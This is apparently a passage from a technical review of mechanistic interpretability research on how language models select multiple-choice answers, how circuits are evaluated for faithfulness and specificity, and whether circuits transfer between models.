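Wiegreffe and colleagues patched only the answer position. Their experiment shows when information about the choice reaches that position, but a model could have made the choice earlier, at another token. For example, if it had selected Mercury at the line break after "Earth", the answer position would contain no information about the choice until an attention head copied it there.

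In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) looked for such a decision in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used school science questions and a version of the colour task that replaced corn with "this object", so that the models could not rely on remembered colours. Their prompts ended in "Answer: (", so the opening bracket was the answer position.

They trained linear classifiers, known as probes, to read information from the residual stream. One probe used the activations at the line break after each option to predict whether that option was right. It worked well from the middle layers onwards. Without retraining, it also identified the right option every time on the colour questions, in layers 12 to 27 of Llama and 20 to 35 of Qwen. The models therefore seem to mark each option as right or wrong soon after processing it.

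Another probe predicted which of the four options the model would choose. In the middle layers, it could already do so at the line break after the last option. At the tokens of "Answer: (", its accuracy was low until the later layers, where it rose sharply.

On an ordinary prompt, the second option is always "B", so this probe could be detecting either an option's place in the list or its letter. To find out which, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters while keeping the options in the same order, and tested the probe without retraining it. After the last option, the probe still predicted the winner's place well, but it failed to predict its new letter at any layer. Near the answer position, the probe predicted the letter almost perfectly in the late layers, but not the place.

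This is good evidence that the early signal for the winning option represents its position, but information about the letter may also be present at that point. The probe was trained on prompts in which position and letter always matched, so it could have relied on the stronger signal and ignored the other.

Wong and colleagues patched the part of the residual stream that the winner probe reads, replacing it with its value from a prompt with a different answer. The patch had almost no effect on the answer at the line break after the last option or at the word "Answer". Its effect rose sharply only at the opening bracket, where it sometimes raised the new letter's logit above its normal level.

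A probe can identify the winning option early, but the patching experiment does not show that the model uses this early signal. The signal may be a by-product, with later heads reading the model's assessment of each option from that option's own line. The patch may also have missed the part of the signal that affects the answer. Wong and colleagues interpret their findings as a two-stage process in which the model commits to an option and later finds its letter. The probe results support this order, but the patching results do not establish that the model commits early.

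Their other patching experiment is stronger evidence that something important happens before the answer position. They patched the line breaks after the right option and one other option, in prompts where either the two letters or the two option texts had been swapped. On the planet question, swapping the letters would give "B. Venus" and "A. Mercury", changing the right answer from "B" to "A". The scores measure how far a patch from the original prompt restores the logit of "B", with 1 for full restoration.

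| Model | What was swapped | Right-or-wrong signal, matched by letter | Whole vector, matched by option text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Letters | 0.87 | 1.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Option texts | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | Letters | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | Option texts | 0.38 | 0.71 |

For the third column, the researchers changed only the direction that the right-or-wrong probe reads. When they match by letter, the line labelled "B", which now contains Venus, gets the "right" signal that Mercury had in the original prompt, and Mercury's line gets the "wrong" signal. The models then move much of the way back to "B", Llama more than Qwen. The verdicts at the ends of the options therefore affect the answer.

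When Wong and colleagues matched this signal by option text instead, the scores were between −0.28 and 0.05, which they took as a sign that the signal is tied to the letter. A simpler explanation is that the patch changes very little, because it gives Mercury a "right" signal that Mercury already has.

The last column suggests that the line break after an option encodes the option's letter as well as whether the option is correct, so the model can use the letter without returning to the label. In the rows with swapped letters, Mercury is second in both prompts and only its letter differs. If the line break encoded only that the second option was correct, the model would have to look up the second label and would answer "A". Instead, the vector from the original prompt restores much or all of the logit for "B".

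Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the answer position in OLMo receives the choice at layer 24. The model probably evaluates the options earlier and at other tokens, as Llama-3.2 and Qwen3 appear to, but nobody in these studies ran the same test on OLMo.

### The ordering-index account

According to the ordering-index account, a model finds the position of the right option and then looks up its label. Mueller and colleagues expressed this as a testable causal model in their benchmark. The causal model has two variables, the position of the right option and the output letter, and computes the letter from the position.

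To test the account, they patched between prompts that differed in both the position of the correct option and the letters labelling the options. Suppose the model is running on a prompt with options labelled A to D, and the patch comes from a prompt with options labelled K, R, T and W, where the third option is correct. The model should answer "C" if the patch transfers the position and "T" if it transfers the letter.

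Mueller and colleagues used a method called distributed alignment search, which learns a small subspace of the residual stream (here 16 dimensions) whose replacement produces the predicted answer. At the best layer, replacing the place gave the predicted answer this often:

| Task | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour questions | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| Easy science questions | 88% | 84% | Not tested |

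In Gemma, the place was easiest to isolate at the right option's label in the middle layers, and then at the answer position.

This is the most direct evidence for the account, with two qualifications. The scores average over three kinds of prompt pair, and in one of them only the place changes, so transferring either the place or the letter would give the same answer. The method also trains the subspace to pass this kind of test. Success shows that the models contain a signal for place that can control the answer, but they may use other signals too.

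### Matching the content of the options

Other researchers put more weight on the ends of the options than on the labels. Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, described "select-and-copy" heads in the middle layers of 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each option $i$, they compared a head's query at the last token, $q_N$, with its key at the line break after the option, $k_{t_i}$:

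$$S(i) = q_N \cdot k_{t_i}$$

The score leaves out the rotation that these models apply to queries and keys to encode token positions, so it reflects content more than distance. The option with the highest score is treated as the head's answer. A single well-chosen head was often more accurate than the model's own output when the prompt contained no examples, by up to 27.4 percentage points on HellaSwag. The models therefore contain information about the right option that they do not always use in their final answers.

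Tulchinskii and colleagues reported that these heads work regardless of which symbols label the options, and argued that copying by position cannot explain them. Setting the heads' outputs to zero reduced accuracy almost to chance, which is causal evidence that the heads matter, subject to the usual problems with zero ablation. The score is less direct evidence because it leaves out the rotation, so the option with the highest score is not always the one the head attends to most.

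Sun, Kong and colleagues found similar heads while studying how misleading text changes a model's answer (*How LLMs Are Persuaded*, 2026). These "decision heads" attend from the answer position to the line breaks after the options and copy a code for the option they attend to. In Llama-3 8B, the code has four distinct values, again arranged like a tetrahedron. The line breaks already contain these values before the head copies them. When the researchers passed the average vector for an option through the head's value and output matrices, the result had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the head's actual output for that option.

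To check that the heads also work without misleading text, Sun and colleagues used questions with three options, including one saying that the answer could not be determined. A short context left the answer open, and a longer one settled it. They copied one head's output at the answer position from the longer prompt into a run on the shorter one. They tested every head in each model this way on 500 pairs of prompts.

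| Model | Head | Rank among all heads | Answers switched to the one the longer context supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | L17 H24 | 1 of 1,024 | 44.6% |
| Gemma-3 12B | L29 H11 | 1 of 768 | 47.4% |
| OLMo-2 7B | L18 H18 | 1 of 1,024 | 61.0% |
| OLMo-2 7B | L18 H19 | 2 of 1,024 | 40.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | L24 H29 | 1 of 1,152 | 6.0% |

Sun and colleagues had already identified every head in the table except OLMo's L18 H18 as a decision head in their main experiments. Qwen's figure is low partly because the model initially preferred "cannot be determined" by a logit difference of 22.8. The patch moved that difference by more than 11 in favour of the supported answer.

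Decision heads resemble Chinchilla's content gatherers more than its correct letter heads, because they read the ends of the options rather than the labels. But the code they copy doesn't show whether models use an option's position or its letter, because the options are labelled in alphabetical order and the second option is always B.

### Can the accounts be combined?

The accounts conflict less if models choose an option and find its symbol in separate steps. Content gatherers, select-and-copy heads and decision heads all read the ends of the options, where the model stores its judgement of each option, so changing the labels should have little effect on them. Correct letter heads read the labels, so unfamiliar symbols can disrupt them, as they did in Chinchilla.

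A study of a model that also takes images fits this division. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) identified four heads in Qwen2.5-VL that consistently singled out one option's label, whichever symbols labelled the options. They favoured that label more strongly with some symbols than with others.

Researchers still disagree about how a model gets from the chosen option to its letter. Mueller and colleagues' swaps and the switch at layer 29 in OLMo favour the view that the model looks up the letter by the option's position. Wong and colleagues' patches of whole line breaks suggest that information about the letter can be stored with the option. Models might well do both, and four options may be too few to show which method they rely on.

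Work on longer lists supports the view that models use a mixture of mechanisms. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of facts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", followed by questions such as "Who loves pie?" They designed pairs of prompts so that patching activations from one prompt into the other would lead to different answers depending on how the model retrieves the name.

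In Gemma-2 2B, with 20 facts in the list, position determined the answer for facts at the beginning and end. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and many of the other answers were names near the right position. There the model relied more on two other methods. It could use the word "pie" in the question to find the name that goes with it, or use a direct pointer to the name. Gur-Arieh and colleagues needed all three methods to predict the models' outputs accurately.

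These were not multiple-choice questions, but the direct pointer may explain Wong and colleagues' result. In "B. Mercury", the letter comes first, so the position of "B" cannot contain information about Mercury. The end of the line, however, can receive information about the letter and pass on a pointer to it. If this explanation is right, models may rely on an option's place in the list when there are four options, and increasingly on such pointers when there are ten or twenty. Testing this would require long option lists with shuffled letters, so that the place, letter and text of the right option all vary independently.

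## When a circuit counts as an explanation

A method that ranks a model's components and keeps the top 10% returns a circuit for any task, even if the model has no distinct mechanism for it, so researchers need tests that a wrong or uninformative circuit would fail. They use at least six criteria, and a circuit can meet several of them without explaining much.

### Six criteria

Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F(X)$ the average logit difference when a researcher ablates everything outside $X$. Without the baseline that Mueller and colleagues subtract in their benchmark, faithfulness is

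$$\frac{F(C)}{F(M)}$$

A score of 1.3 is as poor a match as 0.7.

To test necessity, a researcher ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the model intact. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare the circuit with a random set $R$ from outside it. The random set has the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. With acc for accuracy,

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(M \setminus R) - \text{acc}(M \setminus C)}{\text{acc}(M)}$$

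A complete circuit contains everything the model can use for the task, including backups. In Wang and colleagues' test, which removes the same heads $K$ from both the circuit and the model, the gap

$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|$$

is then small for every set $K$ within the circuit. A minimal circuit has no superfluous members: for every component $v$ in it, there is some set $K$ of other members for which

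$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))\right|$$

is large. Other researchers use "minimality" simply for the circuit's size as a share of the model's connections.

Consistency concerns individual examples. Li and Subramani extract a separate circuit $C_i$ for each of $n$ examples, and let $S_P$ be the set of components that appear in at least a share $P$ of them. Their measure is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to this common set:

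$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Specificity concerns other tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy that task $A$ loses when a researcher ablates the circuit for task $B$, and there are $T$ tasks, the specificity gap is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

A gap near zero means that a task's own circuit matters no more to it than the circuits for other tasks do.

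A toy model shows how a circuit can meet some of these criteria but not others. Heads A and B each carry the right answer, and both depend on an MLP block G. The logit difference is $3 \times g \times \max(a, b)$, where each variable is 1 if its component works normally and 0 after ablation.

| Proposed circuit | Meets | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| G | Necessity: without G, the logit difference falls from 3 to 0 | Faithfulness: G alone gives 0 |
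| A and G | Faithfulness: the circuit gives 3, like the model | Completeness: without A, the circuit gives 0 but the model still gives 3 |
| A, B, G and an idle head | Faithfulness and completeness | Minimality: removing the idle head never changes anything |
| A, B and G | Faithfulness, completeness and minimality | Specificity, if the circuits for all other tasks also contain G |

A faithful circuit can also be inconsistent. Suppose ten heads replace A and B, and each carries the answer on a different tenth of the prompts. A circuit of G and all ten heads is perfectly faithful, but the circuit for each prompt contains only G and one of the heads. Only G appears in at least half of these circuits, so Reuse@50% is 0.5.

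### Consistency and specificity in five models

Li and Subramani measured consistency and specificity in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and in Qwen3 4B. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the John and Mary task, colour questions, and easy and hard school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every component with EAP-IG or relevance patching and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit was the set of components that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They tested ablations on 200 other examples, then repeated the study with individual MLP neurons instead of heads and blocks.

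| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, relevance patching | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap, percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks recur from one example to the next, but they are barely specific to their task. With EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit did. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their task, but the neurons that recur make up only a small fraction of each example's circuit.

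The small number of MLP blocks explains part of the low specificity. Gemma 2 2B has only 26, and EAP-IG filled most of the 24 places in each example's circuit with them. So circuits for different tasks could differ little, and those for Boolean logic and the John and Mary task were identical. The Llama and Qwen circuits had room for many more heads, but their specificity gaps under EAP-IG were still only −0.6 to 2.7 points. With relevance patching, the gaps were about 13 points for the two Gemma models and close to zero for the other three.

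Li and Subramani first set the ablated outputs to zero, which also removes a component's constant contribution and could make circuits look less specific than they are. They then repeated the test, replacing the outputs with their averages over the target task's corrupted prompts. The gap rose only to 1.6 points for heads and 6.9 points for MLP blocks.

In Llama 3.2 3B, all six EAP-IG circuits included the same 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head attended mostly to the beginning-of-text token. Another put 34% of its attention on the digits in addition problems and 47% on the names in John and Mary prompts. Li and Subramani suggest that such general-purpose parts may help a model generalise. If so, they are worth studying, but finding them in a circuit reveals little about how the model does a particular task.

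Addition was a partial exception. When the researchers ablated only the components in addition's circuit that were missing from another task's, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25% on average. For the other five tasks, ablating such components hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

The search method affected the circuits more than the task did. Li and Subramani measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The EAP-IG and relevance-patching circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks.

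A circuit built from parts that recur across examples can miss the parts that select the answer, as the John and Mary task shows. Ablating the task's neuron circuit did not lower accuracy. Li and Subramani also built circuits in Gemma 2 2B from features learned by sparse autoencoders. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top features greatly reduced the probability of the right name. They concluded that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from example to example. On other tasks, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and had about a tenth as many units.

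They also tracked consistency at ten checkpoints during OLMo-2-1B's training on about 4 trillion tokens. Here they counted only components that appeared in at least 95% of the examples' circuits. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task, and most of the decline came between 76 billion and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main training stage, reuse was 19% to 26% on the John and Mary task and lower on the others. Early accuracy on addition, the colour questions and the science questions was near chance, so high consistency does not show that a model has learned a task.

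A final stage of training on curated data raised accuracy on the colour questions from 38% to 98%, and reuse on that task rose to between 30% and 33%. On the John and Mary task, reuse fell to 7%. A larger version of that task's circuit, built from the top 30% of components, had a necessity of 0.5 to 0.7 for most of training but only 0.09 to 0.13 after the final stage.

### Different circuits, same computation

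Two circuits can share few connections even though the model does the same thing in both cases. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing only how common the words in a prompt were. Five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by answering "D" after "A B C D ... A B C". The words were random and came from one of four frequency bands or from a control mixture. The researchers ran ACDC on three separate samples for each condition and model, which gave 75 circuits.

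The circuits seemed to specialise, since two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands. The difference was 0.013 to 0.032 on the Jaccard index and was statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, circuits were also larger for rarer words.

To find out whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that all five conditions shared, then added those found only in one band's circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the other conditions. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by about 1 point. Connections that seemed specific to rare words therefore helped almost as much with common ones. The researchers call this "phantom specialization".

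Even when the frequency band stayed the same, only 21% to 27% of the connections in Pythia-1.4B appeared in all three extractions. Each circuit still worked about as well on the other samples' prompts as on its own. Redundancy could explain this. If either of two routes can carry the signal, ACDC may drop the first one it tests and then have to keep the other. A slight change in the prompts can change which route ACDC keeps, even though the model uses both in the same way.

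In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the rarer bands transferred better, scoring 92.1% on common words, while circuits from the more common bands scored 71.7% on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. The asymmetry did not carry over to a second task, verb agreement, where rare-word circuits were not consistently larger.

The methods can detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six of these models, where ablation had already confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, the same analysis found circuits that differed in both structure and function. The result for the Pythia models rules out all but very small advantages for a circuit's own band, but differences could still exist at particular token positions or within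 a component.

The scoring rule can hide the redundancy. Many studies score a circuit with all the outgoing connections of its components, including those the search rejected. Under this lenient rule, the core shared by all five conditions appeared nearly as good as a full circuit. Keeping only the selected connections lowered the core's accuracy by 22 points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest.

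Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, draws a stronger conclusion from differences between circuits. Sun avoids a cut-off for membership by giving every connection $e$ a score $c(e)$, the average change in performance after its ablation. For two subtasks $s$ and $s'$, the similarity $K(c_s, c_{s'})$ is the correlation between their rankings of all the connections. A model's circuit is stable to degree $\varepsilon$ if

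$$\mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\left[K(c_s, c_{s'})\right] > \varepsilon$$

for every way of dividing the task that the researcher considers.

Sun divided addition in Gemma 2 2B into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. At a similarity threshold of 0.6, the subtasks formed about five families. For example, problems with a longer first number fell into a different family from problems with a longer second number. Swapping the lengths of the operands also changed accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. Sun infers that the model does not treat addition as commutative.

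The accuracy differences make this reading plausible, but the number of families depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.4, all 64 subtasks belong to one family, and most of the separate families appear between 0.58 and 0.79. The Pythia results also show that circuits can differ in structure without differing in what they compute. Running the circuit from one family on problems from another would test more directly whether the model uses different procedures.

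### Prompts that should break the circuit

A circuit usually comes with a description of the algorithm it carries out, which can be used to predict what happens on new prompts. The standard description of the John and Mary circuit is that the model discards the repeated name and outputs the other, so it should fail when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues had tried such prompts on the full model. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024) tried them on the circuit as well, and added prompts in which "Mary" appeared three times and "John" twice.

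| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

GPT-2 small did worse on the new prompts but still favoured the right name. The circuit did much better than the full model on these prompts, and it did slightly better on the third type than on the original prompts.

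The isolated circuit produced the correct answer because of the ablation. In the original circuit, the second "John" is the only word with a path to the heads that detect repetition. The ablation replaces the signals on all other paths with averages, which removes the evidence that "Mary" is also repeated. Those heads therefore always detect "John" as the repeated name, and the name movers then select "Mary". In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attends mostly to "John". Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", after the label for the second occurrence of the subject.

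Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the altered prompts. The new circuits contained all the original heads, and 92% and 85% of the connections overlapped with the original circuit. The added connections came from the extra words. They take this as evidence that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. Its heads do carry over, but the standard description of the algorithm does not, because it does not explain how the model handles two repeated names. The original prompts could not have shown this, since they repeat only one name.

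### Scores depend on the ablation

If ablation can supply a circuit with the answer, the circuit's faithfulness score depends partly on how the test is done. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then retested the John and Mary circuit, whose published score was 87%. Ablating connections instead of whole heads, at the token positions the circuit specifies, gave a median score well above 100%, although this version of the test matches the original hypothesis best. Scores were lower when they replaced averages with outputs from a single other prompt, and when they ablated at every token position.

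The faithfulness score also depends on whether the results are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives a faithfulness of 98%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 538%, because the second prompt scores 1,000%. In Miller and colleagues' tests, the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, some of which scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

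Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation helps to define the task. They studied a small transformer that they knew to be correct in every detail, because its weights came from a compiled program. At each position, it calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Swapping in its value from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems irrelevant, but setting it to zero breaks the program. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether tracking positions counts as part of the task. When the researchers made the same choice for the search and for the reference circuit, three search methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

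For the John and Mary task, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to include the machinery that makes the model produce a name at all, while mean ablation suits one who wants to know how it chooses between two names. Such differences in the question can explain why some choices of procedure change the result, but not all. Faithfulness also rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the averages, and no difference in the task explains that. Researchers can address this by reporting their procedure and checking whether a conclusion holds under another one, as Li and Subramani's finding of low specificity did.

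### Several explanations of one network

A more basic objection is that many incompatible explanations may pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that the two are not both 1, or check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

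They found 85 circuits within this network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they assigned logic gates to the neurons in every way that matched the neurons' activity. Each circuit had 536 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. They required every intervention on those neurons to change the output as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed, in 159 different placements of their steps onto neurons. Mueller and colleagues used the same kind of test for the ordering-index account of multiple-choice answers.

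As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced that number, but only up to about four gates.

One pragmatic response is that if an explanation predicts what the model will do and how to change it, other explanations may not matter. That is enough for monitoring or editing a model, but not for claiming that it uses one algorithm rather than another. A second response is to set a stricter standard for explanations. These circuits counted as perfect as long as they gave the right outputs when run alone, so a circuit could leave out neurons that the full network relies on. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for whatever an explanation excludes. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would be enough, because an explanation could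 then be rejected just for having one more node than another.

Large models, trained on far more varied data, may also allow fewer alternatives. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who believes this has to show it. The Pythia experiments suggest that multiple circuits persist in real language models. They also make the problem seem less severe, because the circuits they found seemed to be samples of one redundant mechanism rather than different algorithms.

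### Dormant pathways

The third objection is that patching part of a component's activity, such as a single direction, can change the answer through a pathway the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be a component's activity on two prompts. Patching a direction $v$ of length 1 from the first prompt into the second gives

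$$x_B + \left(v\cdot x_A - v\cdot x_B\right)v$$

Now suppose $v$ combines two perpendicular directions of length 1:

$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}\right)$$

Activity along the disconnected direction differs between the prompts, by an amount $d$, but later layers cannot read it. Activity along the dormant direction could change the answer, but it is the same on both prompts. Neither direction explains the model's choice. The patch, however, adds

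$$\frac{d}{2}\left(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}\right)$$

If $d$ is 4, the difference along one direction changes activity along the dormant direction by 2, which may change the answer. A search that optimises the direction for its effect on the answer can find such combinations.

Makelov and colleagues found a direction within one MLP block of GPT-2 small that seemed to encode the position of a name in John and Mary prompts, although that block contributes almost nothing to the circuit. They argue that MLP blocks are especially prone to such misleading directions because a block has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so many patterns of neuron activity cancel out before they reach the stream. They also showed that a ROME-style edit can work by activating a dormant pathway. This could explain why Hase and colleagues successfully edited facts in layers where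 tracing found no sign of them.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion so broadly that the definition covers some intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the practical cases of illusion to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argue that an explanation found this way can still predict and control the model's behaviour.

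Part of the disagreement is about what the explanation is for. A direction that reliably changes the answer is useful for control, whether or not the model normally uses it. Whether it also explains how the model chooses depends on whether the pathway was active before the patch. If patching the direction has a large effect but patching the whole component has none, the pathway may have been inactive. In the toy case, patching the whole component changes nothing that later layers can use.

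Makelov and colleagues also used the method to find a direction for the same position information that did play a role in the model's normal computation, and they confirmed that role with further experiments. They consider patches to the residual stream less prone to the problem than patches inside an MLP block. The evidence for the ordering-index account comes from the residual stream, so it is less likely to have this problem, but it still could.

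### Variation within one model

These results affect any comparison between models. In the experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues, two extractions of a copying circuit from the same Pythia-1.4B model overlapped by only 0.385 on average when the words came from the same frequency band. If a researcher fine-tuned the model, searched again and found an overlap of 0.37 with the original circuit, this would not show that fine-tuning had replaced most of the circuit, because the overlap would have been nearly as low without fine-tuning.

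High overlap can mislead too. Li and Subramani found an average overlap of 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks in one model, so the same overlap between two versions of a model on one task may not mean that they do it in the same way.

Comparing circuits between models requires at least two baselines, both measured within a single model using the same search method and circuit size. The first is the overlap between circuits from repeated extractions for one task, and the second is the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks. Overlap between models is evidence of a change only if it is clearly below the first baseline, and evidence of a shared mechanism only if it is clearly above the second. When the two baselines are close together, overlap can't show whether the mechanism changed or is shared, so researchers have to test what the circuits compute.

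## What "the same circuit" in two models can mean

A researcher can measure the overlap between two circuits in the same model by counting the heads and connections they share. To compare circuits from different models, the researcher must first decide which heads correspond. The simplest choice is to match them by layer and head number, so that layer 30, head 13 in one model corresponds to layer 30, head 13 in the other.

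### Why head numbers do not match

*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared same-numbered heads in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. It used an attention signal for detecting hallucinations, which at certain heads is low when the model is probably making something up. For one hallucinated token, the signal at layer 30, head 13 was close to its maximum in Llama and close to zero in Mistral. Across all 1,024 heads, the correlation between the two models was 0.04. The paper illustrates the mismatch with one token but reports the same pattern for the other hallucinated tokens.

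Head numbers can't identify matching heads in two models because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. A layer adds up its heads' outputs, so swapping all the weights of heads 3 and 7 leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Layers run in a fixed order, but layer 20 is near the end of a 24-layer model and in the middle of a 40-layer one.

Two models would therefore show a correlation near zero even if they contained identical heads in a different order. Bar-Shalom and colleagues found signs that some attention signals recur at different positions. They trained a monitor that ignores the order of heads and tested it on models not used in training. Across 16 models, it detected hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) better than competing methods, by up to 14 points on a 100-point scale. Matching the heads first and then training an ordinary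 classifier worked less well. Perhaps many heads have no exact counterpart, or the matching procedure was poor.

Head numbers are more useful for comparing versions of one model, such as those before and after fine-tuning, because further training starts from the existing heads. Researchers can also patch activations from one version into the other.

### Five levels of sameness

Two models could have "the same circuit" in at least five senses. The table uses the John and Mary task to show how models could match in one sense but not in the next.

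| What is the same | Test | How the models could still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Head coordinates | Do the same-numbered heads have large patching effects? | Layer 9, head 9 matters in both, but copies the right name in one and lowers its logit in the other |
| Component roles | Do heads in both models attend to and write the same kinds of things? | Both have induction heads, but these influence the S-inhibition heads in only one model |
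| Connections between roles | Does path patching find the same links between groups of heads? | S-inhibition heads redirect the name movers in both, but signal the repeated name's position in one and the name itself in the other |
| Algorithm | Does changing each intermediate value change the answer as the algorithm predicts? | Both signal the position, but encode it in unrelated ways |
| Representations | Do activations translated from one model into the other have the same effect? | The models may still differ on other tasks |

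The levels are not strictly ordered. A model with its heads in a different order fails the first test but passes the others, and two models could follow the same algorithm while dividing the work differently. The relevant level depends on what the comparison is for. Transferring a monitor that reads a particular head requires finding that head's counterpart in the new model. Predicting that repeating both names will confuse a model requires knowing only that the model relies on detecting a repeated name.

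The axes of the residual stream are as arbitrary as the order of the heads, so comparing representations between models requires translating one model's axes into the other's. Researchers often use a linear map. A more flexible translation would make a match less informative, because it might do part of the computation.

### Weak and strong universality

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, split Olah and colleagues' universality hypothesis into a strong and a weak version. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Under weak universality, models share underlying principles, but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. In the table's terms, weak universality requires only the same algorithm, while strong universality also requires the same representations.

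Chughtai and colleagues explain what is at stake. If universality holds, lessons from small models will transfer to the large models that people use. If it is false, researchers should put more effort into automated methods that can interpret large models directly. The case for transfer rests on three premises:

1. Models trained on similar data in similar ways find similar solutions to a task.
2. Those solutions break down into the same parts.
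3. Interpretability methods recover those parts.

If all three are true, an explanation found in one model should also hold in another.

The first premise is plausible because similar data and training methods favour the same kinds of solution. But training rewards correct predictions, and several algorithms may predict equally well. The random starting weights, or a small difference in architecture, could then determine which one a model learns.

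The second premise can fail even when two models use the same algorithm. GPT-2 small has three name movers, but another model might use one head for the same job, or ten, or do part of it in an MLP block. The description of the algorithm would then carry over without the list of parts.

The third premise is doubtful because different search methods find different circuits even in a single model, and one circuit can fit several interpretations. An apparent difference between models may therefore come from the method. An apparent similarity may also come from the method, if it mostly finds general-purpose components.

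Even fairly reliable premises give only modest support for transfer. If each of the three held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three would hold only about half the time.

### Two ways to add on a circle

Small networks are good for testing the first premise because researchers can train hundreds of them on a task whose mathematics they fully understand. A common choice is modular addition, in which counting starts again from zero on reaching a fixed number $n$, as hours do on a clock. With $n = 12$, 8 + 6 = 2.

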